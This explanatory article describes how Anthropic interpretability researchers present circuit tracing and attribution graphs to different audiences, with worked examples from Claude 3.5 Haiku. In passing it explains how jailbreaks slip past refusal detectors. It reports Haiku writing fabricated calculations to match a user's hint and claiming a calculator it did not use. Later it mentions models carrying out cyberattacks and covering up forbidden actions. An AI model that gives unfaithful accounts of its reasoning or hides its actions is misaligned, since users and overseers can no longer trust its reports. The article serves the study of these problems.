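# How Anthropic's interpretability researchers explain model internals to the public

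## The speakers, their talks and the comparison with biology

Claude is a large language model, a neural network that responds to text with text. Anthropic, the American company that trains it, has a team working on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model that produce its behaviour. In March 2025 the team published two long papers. *Circuit Tracing* described a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported the results of applying it, mostly to a small production model called Claude 3.5 Haiku. Since then three of the researchers, Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, have been explaining the work to people, most of whom will never read the papers.

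Batson has a doctorate in mathematics from MIT and spent seven years in computational biology before joining Anthropic, where he leads the work on circuits, the chains of influence inside a model. Lindsey has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, which involves modeling recordings from animal brains without handling the animals. He now leads the "model psych" team within the interpretability group. Ameisen comes from applied machine learning. He wrote a handbook on building machine-learning products and fine-tuned Anthropic's production models before he switched to interpretability and became lead author of *Circuit Tracing*.

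Their main appearances since April 2025:

- 14 April 2025: Ameisen presents the two papers to machine-learning practitioners in TWIML AI's *Exploring the "Biology" of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen* (2025).
- Spring 2025: Batson, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, lectures to CS25, Stanford's course on transformers, the network design behind current language models.
- 30 May 2025: Frazier, Batson and Patja (2025), in *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works*, bring the research to Lawfare's audience of lawyers and policy specialists.
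- 6 June 2025: Ameisen talks to AI engineers in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*.
- 12 June 2025: Batson talks to a general audience in Pushkin's *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem.
- 15 August 2025: all three appear in Anthropic's own video.
- November 2025: Ameisen talks to Ben Lorica, for software developers, in O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*.
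- 23 April 2026: Lindsey (2026), in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, is the guest of his father, Brink Lindsey, on The Permanent Problem, a policy podcast from the Niskanen Center.
- 31 August 2026: Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, lectures at a mathematics institute.
- September 2026: Ameisen joins the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly on his live show, and O'Reilly (2026), in *What AI Can Teach Us About Being Human*, writes up the conversation.
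- November 2026: Ameisen appears on Lenny's Podcast, which product managers and founders follow.

The technical level of the explanations varies a lot. Batson showed the Stanford students the objective function, but for Lawfare's listeners he used the image of a horse that stops for no reason its rider can discover. Ameisen told Latent Space that starting at the top level and working down to the fine details suits this field. The spring 2025 release was layered in this way, from a two-minute video for everyone to a methods paper for specialists.

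The August 2025 video is the fullest joint account. It runs 59 minutes and is hosted by Stuart Ritchie of Anthropic's research communications team. According to *Anthropic Discussion about how LLM think* (2026), Ritchie opens by asking whether people using a language model are talking to an autocomplete, a search engine, or something that thinks, perhaps even as a person does. The written summary *Interpretability* covers the rest of the conversation. The researchers begin with the comparison to biology and how they look inside a model, then describe odd concepts they have found in Claude, including Ameisen's example of a pattern that responds to gushing flattery. They go on to discuss cases where a model's written reasoning does not match its computation, why models make things up, and how they plan rhymed verse. They finish with safety and the tools the team still needs.

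### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Batson explained the process to Frazier and colleagues. Each word becomes a list of numbers, and the lists go into the network. Each neuron, a very simple computing unit, takes in some numbers, adds and multiplies them, applies a threshold and passes a new number to other neurons. The network then outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

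A model's weights are the numbers by which its neurons multiply their inputs, and they start out random. In pre-training, the first phase of training, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text, compares the network's scores with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight so that this token would have scored a little higher. After enough adjustments, the network predicts text well.

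A language model turns words into numbers, does a lot of matrix multiplication and produces a word. At Stanford, Batson called this complete answer to "how does it work?" unsatisfying, because nobody can use it to work out what the model will or won't be able to do. Researchers then hoped that individual neurons would have recognizable jobs. Many neurons in image classifiers do, such as detecting edges, eyes or cars, but neurons in language models mostly don't. Batson showed the students one that responded to computer code, some Chinese, some mathematics and a passage about hemlock for Socrates, among other texts.

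Ameisen gave Latent Space the leading explanation, which researchers call the superposition hypothesis. A language model needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, including every colour, every city and the streets in each city. So it fits them in as directions. If two neurons are the axes of a flat sheet of paper, two concepts could have an axis each. Five concepts can still fit if they point outward like the spokes of a wheel, but then no two are at right angles, and each neuron takes part in several concepts. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

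If that is right, the thing to look for is a pattern across many neurons, and dictionary learning is the method for finding such patterns. Record the activity of one layer of the model on a very large number of tokens (Batson speaks of a billion) and stack the recordings into a matrix $X$, with one row per token and one column per neuron. Then look for two smaller pieces, a dictionary $D$ whose rows are patterns across neurons, and a table $A$ recording how much of each pattern every token uses, so that $X \approx AD$. Training minimises

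$$\|X - AD\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises using many patterns at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The team spent some months on cleverer versions before finding that a plain one-layer network, a sparse autoencoder, worked once they made it big enough.

Each pattern in the dictionary is called a feature, and it usually stands for one recognisable concept. *Unlocking AI understanding*, Anthropic's leaflet for lay readers, gives the examples "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris". Researchers don't tell the algorithm which concepts to look for. They label a feature afterwards by collecting the texts on which it is active. The team extracted about 30 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and Batson told Pushkin's listeners that this was far from everything in there.

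One famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active when the bridge's name appears in English or other languages, when the input is a photograph of the bridge, and when a text mentions driving from San Francisco to Marin, a trip that crosses the bridge. The team then tried an intervention, which means turning a feature up, down or off in the original model to test what it causes. They left the feature on permanently and let the public chat with the modified model. When it was asked for a recipe for a date, its answer included pasta the colour of the sunset over the Pacific and dinner with a view of the bridge.

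Ameisen told Latent Space that the team later decided the bridge feature's label was inaccurate. The feature stood for something closer to awe at the bridge's beauty, which is why the altered model gushed so much. Researchers guess a feature's name from examples, and even a good guess can miss what the feature does. Batson's complaint was that the whole catalogue of features lists what a model represents but leaves out how the model recognised the bridge or what it does with that information. That gap led the team to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which.

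The papers distinguish neurons from features, but the speakers often don't in their talks, where "neuron" nearly always means feature. Lindsey told his father's audience about neurons that represent a concept. On O'Reilly's podcast, Ameisen talked about looking for "the basketball neuron", moments after explaining that it is usually groups of neurons that mean something. A newcomer who takes this shorthand literally will imagine that each idea has its own labelled unit, which turned out to be wrong.

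### The case for calling it biology

At Stanford, Batson told the students that language models "should be thought of as grown, not built". In his analogy, the architecture is a scaffold, the data are nutrients, and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is the sun the model grows towards. The phrase is older than his lecture, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits a version of it to Chris Olah, who leads the interpretability team. Outside Anthropic, Neel Nanda, who runs interpretability research at Google DeepMind, describes models the same way on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

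The comparison with biology rests on an argument about method. Engineers write every line of ordinary software and can step through the code to see which line ran. Nobody wrote such lines for Claude's behaviour, not even a rule to answer a greeting with a greeting. Training kept whatever adjustments improved prediction, much as natural selection kept traits that helped organisms survive and reproduce, and neither process produces a specification. Lindsey extends the parallel in the video. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet people spend their days thinking about other things. Similarly, the pressure to predict the next token may have produced intermediate goals and abstractions that don't look like prediction.

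Since no document lists these strategies, researchers have to find them by watching the model and interfering with it. Ameisen compares this to studying a mouse, where researchers see which parts light up, turn one off and check whether the behaviour stops. Batson compares it to virology, where researchers remove a piece of a virus and check whether it still infects people. He also finds the redundancy familiar, because a model usually still does its job after random parts are knocked out. This redundancy makes the tests harder to interpret, because a part whose removal changes nothing may still have been doing work that another part took over.

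Batson contrasts this with a "physics" of language models, such as a series of papers that treat them as dynamical systems evolving during training. Physicists hope for compact laws, but Batson told Pushkin's host, Jacob Goldstein, that biologists don't find that kind of beauty in nature, and that anyone who wants a simple account of the immune system, with its roughly two thousand genes and 150 cell types, won't get one. By August 2026 he was using both comparisons. In the abstract of his lecture to mathematicians, he likens networks before training to physical systems, which field theory and random matrices can describe, and trained networks to biological ones, full of accidents and idiosyncrasies from the world they developed in.

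The comparison with biology also defines what kind of answer the team wants. Batson used the tennis player Serena Williams as an example to explain to Frazier and colleagues how interpretability differs from explainability. When she misses a shot, a commentator might say she was distracted or had an injury last week. That explanation makes sense to the audience but may be false. An interpretation aims to be mechanically correct, so it describes the physical process, including where she stepped, how her knee moved, how low she swung and which muscle fibres contracted late because they were short of fuel. On this view, a model's fluent account of its own answer counts only as an explanation until someone has checked it against the model's internals.

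### Where the comparison breaks

AI models are easier to experiment on than animal brains. "We have, like, one brain, and we can study it a billion times," Batson told the Stanford class, while neuroscientists struggle to record perhaps 0.1% of an animal's neurons, at a time resolution a thousand times too coarse. Unlike an animal, a model never tires, dies or needs coaxing to do a task. Researchers can record every neuron, alter any of them, and rerun exactly the same moment with one thing changed. Lindsey says this is a big reason he left neuroscience.

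Strad, a recent graduate who wrote up the video for the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that if neuroscientists expect to understand the brain one day, people studying something so much more accessible should expect to succeed too. Lindsey's experience weakens that inference. He says that the experimental limits have gone and "we still don't really understand what's going on inside language models", so access was evidently not the only obstacle.

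The nearest thing to a published objection to "grown" concerns this same difference. Henry (2026), who says he is not a full-time researcher, responds in the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* to a physicist's talk that went from calling models "grown" to calling them black boxes. Henry thinks the label "black box" confuses being unable to look inside with not yet fully understanding what one sees. Someone who only sends text to a company's server cannot look inside, but someone who holds the weights can read the internal state layer by layer. Nobody calls a worm with 302 neurons a black box, even though biologists still argue about its full wiring diagram, which they have had since the 1980s.

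Henry is right about this, though his point applies more to the retellings than to the speakers. Batson made the modest claim to Lawfare that an AI is a black box "compared to normal software". The newsletter EC's *Nobody Knows How AI Thinks, Until You Interrupt It Mid‐Thought* drops the qualification and has its readers picture an organism opaque even to its makers. Henry's distinction also matters in practice. Claude's weights are not public, so "we can look inside" is true of Claude only for Anthropic's staff, and outsiders have to work on open models.

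"Grown" and "evolved" are also different metaphors, and neither fits well. A plant grows according to an inherited genome, which a model doesn't have. Evolution selects among random variants in a population, whereas training adjusts a single network by calculating which change to each weight would reduce the error. Evolution and training are alike only in that both select for results and leave the mechanism unexplained. That similarity is enough to support the argument about method, but it gives no reason to expect a model to have an organism's other properties, such as a drive to survive.

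A bigger difference from biology is that developers shape the model on purpose. After pre-training, they fine-tune it into an assistant character and later correct behavior they dislike. Batson's example is jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to start a forbidden answer before the parts that detect harmful requests are active enough to stop it. Anthropic was already adding training conversations in which the assistant breaks off mid-sentence and refuses, and Batson told Pushkin's listeners that looking inside the model had convinced the team to add many more. Nobody shapes wild animals this way. Breeding, or training a horse, would be a closer comparison, and Batson did use a horse as his example on Lawfare.

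Even so, the shaping is indirect. Ameisen explained on O'Reilly's podcast that a programmer who finds a bug can correct the faulty line, while a researcher who finds a fault in a model generally has to retrain it on different examples. He likened this to doing neuroscience on a child but being able to change only the school curriculum. Anthropic chooses the training examples but not the mechanism by which the network learns from them, so it is still accurate to say that nobody wrote the strategies, even though someone often did intend the behaviour.

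Batson himself raises the last difference. Biology has a theory of where its structures come from. In the abstract of his August 2026 lecture, he writes that his team has found plenty of "biological" and even "psychological" phenomena and tied some of them to specific vectors and matrices, but that "we lack a strong theory" of what in the data, the model and the optimisation gives rise to them. He calls the current practice artisanal and offers the mathematicians a list of open problems. Until someone solves many of them, the team can study the model it has but can say little about what the next training run will produce.

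## Attribution graphs as the speakers explain them, and what they miss

The speakers usually introduce attribution graphs with the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Haiku might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending in training. Both would produce "Austin", so the only way to find out is to trace what happened between the prompt and the answer.

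### A copy built from features

Haiku is a transformer, a model in which two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) contain the neurons and process the information at each position separately. Every layer adds its result to the residual stream, a list of running totals at each position that later layers read.

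The features of 2024 described the activity in one layer. To trace a computation, the team needed features that could stand in for the MLPs and do their work. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reads the residual stream and learns to predict what each MLP will output. The activities of its features at layer $\ell$ are

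$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right),$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer, $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is a table of learned weights for reading it, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} ,$$

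where $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the weights with which features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \,\left\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\right\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features in each layer, and $y^{\ell}$ is the MLP's true output. As in dictionary learning, the first sum measures reconstruction error, the second penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ balances them. In the second sum, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activity of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the size of that feature's writing weights. The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The constant $c$ sets how quickly it levels off.

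Batson told the Stanford students that the features write to many layers so that one feature can represent what would otherwise be dozens of near-copies. Some predictions are simple word pairs that the first layer can settle, but the model still has to carry the result through every later layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less true to the model. In the layer-by-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this.

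Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces the replacement model, which on its own is a mediocre copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original about half the time, on prompts that left out the easiest predictions. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, about 235 of them active on a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%.

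So the team patches the copy separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and hold those fixed in the copy. At every layer they also add an error term, the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The patched copy then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The patches guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the copy gets to "Austin" in the same way as Haiku.

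### From Dallas to Austin

With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple multiplication. If a source feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and its total connection to a target $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the arrow between them has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} ,$$

and the arrows that arrive at a feature add up to its total input. The program starts from the output, "Austin", finds which features contributed to it, then finds what contributed to those, and continues back to the words of the prompt.

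Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning removes the features and arrows that have little influence on the output, directly or through others. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold, which reduced the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so a researcher reads through them, labels them and groups similar ones into "supernodes". For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to the state's politics and courts, and another to phrases like "everything's bigger in Texas". Both appear in a single box marked "Texas" in the diagram that the audience sees.

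The finished diagram has two main routes. In one, Dallas features activate Texas features. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that push the model to name a capital. The routes meet in features that promote "Austin". There is also a direct arrow from Texas to the output. Batson explained this arrow by saying that anyone thinking about Texas might just be thinking about Austin.

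All this describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. The team tests it by intervening in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper, Batson and colleagues report that suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" group almost unchanged, and Haiku then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group instead, Haiku gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

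The swap experiments are the most persuasive part. The team ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of California features. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in Georgia features produced "Atlanta", and Byzantine Empire features produced "Constantinople". Features that didn't represent a US state had to be injected more strongly, which may mean they fit less naturally into the circuit.

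These results deserve more weight than the changes inside the diagram, because the team's technique did not guarantee that the model would output "Sacramento". The technique does hold activity at its altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. Batson and colleagues acknowledge this and treat changes in the model's output as the main test.

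### Would word association be enough?

Someone following the Stanford lecture on Zoom objected that words like these often appear together on the internet, so simple statistics might explain the answer. Batson replied that Houston also appears near Dallas in the training data, and the model doesn't say Houston, so it must be using "capital" as well. But he conceded much of the point. Some arrows in the graph were weak, and the model also gives "Austin" for the ungrammatical "the capital of Dallas is", so having "capital" and "Dallas" close together may be enough to produce the answer.

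The companion paper is consistent with this concession, since it describes two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. Ameisen put the case more strongly to Latent Space, arguing that a memorised answer would need no intermediate step, and that changing the step changes the answer. One of the hosts thought this nearly disproved the "stochastic parrot" view that language models only recombine text they have seen. Ameisen agreed that the label didn't fit, but added that some readers of the same paper see a bunch of heuristics mashed together.

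The swaps rule out pure recitation, because a memorised sentence would have no place to substitute California. They don't measure how much the model relies on Texas when nothing is swapped. The researchers push the Texas features below zero, which could also override a shortcut that would have produced "Austin" without those features. Haiku can reach the answer in two steps, and at least partly does, but anyone who describes this as the only route is claiming more than Batson did.

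### What the graphs leave out

Someone at Stanford also asked whether the examples were hand-picked. Batson answered that on about 40% of the prompts they try, "we can see some non-trivial part of what's going on". The companion paper reports satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, probably because seeing a non-trivial part is a lower standard. Both figures are the researchers' own impressions, and the published cases come from the successes. In the method's favour, Batson pointed out that starting a graph takes about a minute of a researcher's time and requires no prior guess about the mechanism.

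Attention is the biggest gap. Batson called the decision to leave it out expedient and said "It loses a lot". The Dallas graph shows information about Dallas reaching the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there. The omission does little harm in this case, but in others it removes the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks option B as correct, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. Batson suspects that attention also matters when one of several strategies available to a model wins out. If so, he said, the method is "totally blind" to the choice.

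The error terms cause a different problem, because they feed into other nodes but nothing feeds into them and nobody can interpret them. Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, and the team wanted to know how it had recognised the request. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace it any further.

The labels and groups depend on human judgement. When Latent Space's host asked whether there was a guy at Anthropic who labels all the features, Ameisen said "I'm the guy". The label is often easy to choose, as with a feature he showed that was active just before the word "habit" in example after example. The grouping is harder to defend. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. A box marked "say during" would therefore combine narrower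 features that a person has decided to treat as the same. No method they tried for automating the grouping covered all the cases they needed, though Ameisen expects Claude to be able to do it. The team settles its labels and groups before it measures the effect of an intervention, which prevents the most obvious kind of self-deception.

The interventions are also stronger than anything in the model's normal operation. Batson told the students that the team often turns a feature off by double the amount it was on, probably because other parts of the model do the same job. He added that the model "goes off the rails" if they push too hard. Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether small changes in the copy have the same effects as in the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences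 grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore much more trustworthy for coarse claims, such as that Texas matters to "Austin", than for exact chains across many layers.

Finally, each graph explains one token on one prompt. A model that writes out its reasoning may produce 6,000 tokens, and Ameisen said it wasn't feasible to read 6,000 graphs. He also compared explaining one prompt to knowing why a car stalled on a particular hill, when people may want to know how a combustion engine works.

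### What other audiences heard

Batson also used the Dallas question on Lawfare's podcast, but only to show why a correct answer doesn't reveal whether a model has memorised it. He left out the graph and the swaps. He did explain the idea of switching a feature off and watching the result, using the example of a rhyming poem. On the method's limits, he said that the team could follow a small production model step by step on "short prompts, a hundred words or something", and that the field was "still in elementary school". The success rate, attention and the error terms didn't come up. Viewers of the August 2025 video at least learn from its ending that the method is unfinished.

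Lawyers don't need to hear about the error terms, but omitting the success rate is more serious, because much of the Lawfare conversation was about AI systems helping to decide court cases and whether anyone could check their stated reasons. A listener who hears that researchers can see the steps will probably assume that they usually can. Batson estimated that same spring that researchers see part of what the model is doing on fewer than half of the prompts they try, which are far shorter than a case file.

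### Outsiders try the method

Around the end of May 2025, Anthropic released open-source tools for making attribution graphs, together with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. In a Latent Space interview published a week later, Ameisen told listeners that ready-made transcoders existed for some of the open Gemma and Llama models, and suggested that they pick a prompt a model handles well or badly and look at what happens inside the model.

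The AI company Goodfire chose a harder test, on a task whose mechanism researchers already partly knew. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines how GPT-2 Small, an old 12-layer model, completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues had found neurons that suppress years before the starting date and promote years after it.

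Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoder, with about 590,000 features. Its replacement model reached 59% token accuracy, in line with Anthropic's results. Using the graph for the 1711 sentence, the researchers found sensible features, including some that are active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. One of these was active even before a later date in Roman numerals. But when the researchers varied the starting year, several of the most influential features didn't behave like Hanna's neurons. One promoted 62 as the ending even when the war had begun in 1790. Another had an effect only for starting years between 1706 and 1714.

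Goodfire considers this a successful replication with some puzzling differences, which seems fair. The method found relevant parts of the model without researchers specifying what to look for. But it divided the computation differently from the neurons that carry it out, possibly into many narrow features where the model has a few general ones. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, since Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt and measured each one's effect in isolation. Because the mechanism was already known, the graph could be checked against it, which isn't possible in Anthropic's case studies. The graph was useful for finding where to look, but less helpful for working out how the model compares numbers.

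### The forecast of May 2025

On Lawfare, Batson also said he expected "some traction" in "a year or two" on explaining more complex decisions. His example was a panel of AI judges, where people might ask which parts of the input led to a decision, where in training that came from and which values the model was acting on. He based this on the pace of the field. Two years earlier the team had been studying a single-layer model, and now it could trace steps in a production model.

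The first big development afterwards came in December 2025, when Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It had moved to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well and measuring progress by experiment. The team believed that this approach had already shown more promise. Smith and colleagues motivate the approach with an example from Anthropic, where Lindsey's team had altered a model's internal activity during safety tests.

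Anthropic's researchers also wanted tools that are easier to read. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Batson, Lindsey and Ameisen, introduced a method that turns internal activity into ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the numbers from a point inside the model under study and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the numbers. The researchers train the two together by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the estimate is close to the original. Anthropic's summary for the public, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that the team developed the method because sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, though they had taught it a lot, "don't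 speak for themselves".

This removes much of the labelling by hand, but a description could contain false details and still allow the good reconstruction that training rewards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used independent methods to check their findings from a real safety audit. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents without it. But a description of the activity at one point doesn't explain how the model got there, which was Batson's original complaint about the catalogue of features. For the Dallas prompt, such a tool might describe Haiku as representing Texas, and someone would still have to swap in California to learn whether that representation affects the answer.

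In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner found that a feature's downstream connections help predict whether adjusting it will change the model's behaviour. In the October edition, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a simpler tool called the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Their version was better at revealing the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Texas in the Dallas prompt is one such result.

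The team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. By December 2026 it had officially changed direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Another reason is the need to explain why Claude and other systems have misbehaved seriously, including through cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

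According to Lindsey, those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation drove the decision. These are close to the questions Batson asked about the AI judges, and the team was working on them in real incidents about eighteen months after he spoke. His forecast of "some traction" was modest, but it has held up. The team made this progress by broadening its tools and giving up full decomposition as its main goal, rather than by gradually extending attribution graphs to longer and harder prompts, as a Lawfare listener might have expected. Batson's question about where in training a decision comes from remains the hardest of the three, and Lindsey still lists predicting how training will shape a model's alignment among the things the team needs interpretability for.

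## What the talks mean by thinking and planning

At Stanford, Batson listed three common claims about language models: that they only match patterns in their training data, that they use only shallow rules, and that they work one word at a time. Batson described these as somewhere between myths, outdated claims, and claims that are true on one philosophical reading but miss the point, and spent most of the lecture arguing against them.

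Models do match patterns, rely on rules of thumb and write one word after another, as some of his own examples show. He claimed that they also learn abstract representations, so they can match on meaning as well as wording. They run many computations side by side, and the combination can be more exact than any of its parts. While a model is producing one word, it may already be preparing a later one. The evidence comes mostly from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, so it is mostly about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

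### Concepts shared between languages

Batson asked the class whether there was a French Claude and a Chinese Claude inside Claude. To find out, Batson and colleagues had Haiku complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs looked similar. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, and other features that track the language of the text turned largeness into "big", "grand" or the Chinese word. Of 27 features in the shared part of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three graphs after pruning.

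The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using, though the new features had to be about six times as strong as normal. To see whether the sharing went beyond one sentence, they took paragraphs on many topics, translated them, and compared the sets of features active on two versions, $F_1$ and $F_2$:

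$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|} .$$

The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words, and much higher in the middle. Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, and refers to a kind of universal "language of thought". The full paper qualifies this, finding that English is still the default because the features for largeness connect more strongly to English words than to words in other languages.

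Batson's favourite evidence of abstraction is a feature for arithmetic. It is active when Haiku adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but also in text that contains no written sum. For example, it is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

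Another example is a column of figures that Batson couldn't interpret until he pasted it into Claude. It listed astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. The current one had started at minute 6, and Haiku was predicting it would end at minute 45. Matching against similar training examples doesn't explain why Haiku uses the same arithmetic in both cases. Researchers still don't know how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition.

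### Adding 36 and 59

Transformers can do some computations in fewer layers by working in parallel. Batson pointed out that adding 100 numbers one after another would take about 100 layers, whereas adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on takes only about $\log_2 100 \approx 7$.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One uses only the last digits, where the feature for 6 plus 9 indicates that the sum ends in 5. The other estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. Neither path gets the answer alone, but numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be closer to 95 than to 85 or 105, and 92 is.

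Each path is a shallow rule. The last-digit path is a memorised table, much like the one children learn, and Batson and colleagues call the parts heuristics. So someone who describes the model as a bundle of heuristics is right about the parts, and the disagreement is over whether the model is only that. Together, a rough guess and a table of last digits produce an exact answer, including for sums that Haiku need not have seen before.

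### The rabbit at the line break

The planning example is a couplet. The researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected it to improvise until the last word and only then look for one that rhymed and made sense. According to Anthropic's summary, the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

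The graph showed that at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same intervention at any other word didn't change the ending.

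The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like", and suppressing "rabbit" changed that part of the line to suit "habit". This effect matters more than the ending because it shows Haiku writing towards a target. Batson told the students that the model "has done some planning in some sense", meaning that it had a destination and wrote something to get there.

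The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in the injected word 70% of the time. One published success ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

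### Explanations that don't match the computation

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph shows no such procedure. Batson and colleagues say the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to add by getting sums right or wrong, without being shown a method.

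In a second, more troubling case, the researchers asked Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute internally, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph shows that it had divided the user's 4 by 5, so that multiplying by 5 would give the user's answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps changed to match it. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, Haiku worked out the root properly and ignored a wrong suggestion, but the written explanations for the two problems look equally sound.

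Batson told the class that "sometimes the model is lying to you", but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. A liar hides a truth he knows. Haiku hadn't computed the cosine, and the addition case suggests that it may not have access to its own method. The paper more accurately calls Haiku's use of the hint "motivated reasoning", and uses "bullshitting" for a version where Haiku falsely claimed to have used a calculator. The team couldn't say why Haiku used the hint. Batson suspected a habit from pre-training, where a hint in the text usually helps predict what comes next.

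### Familiar names and invented answers

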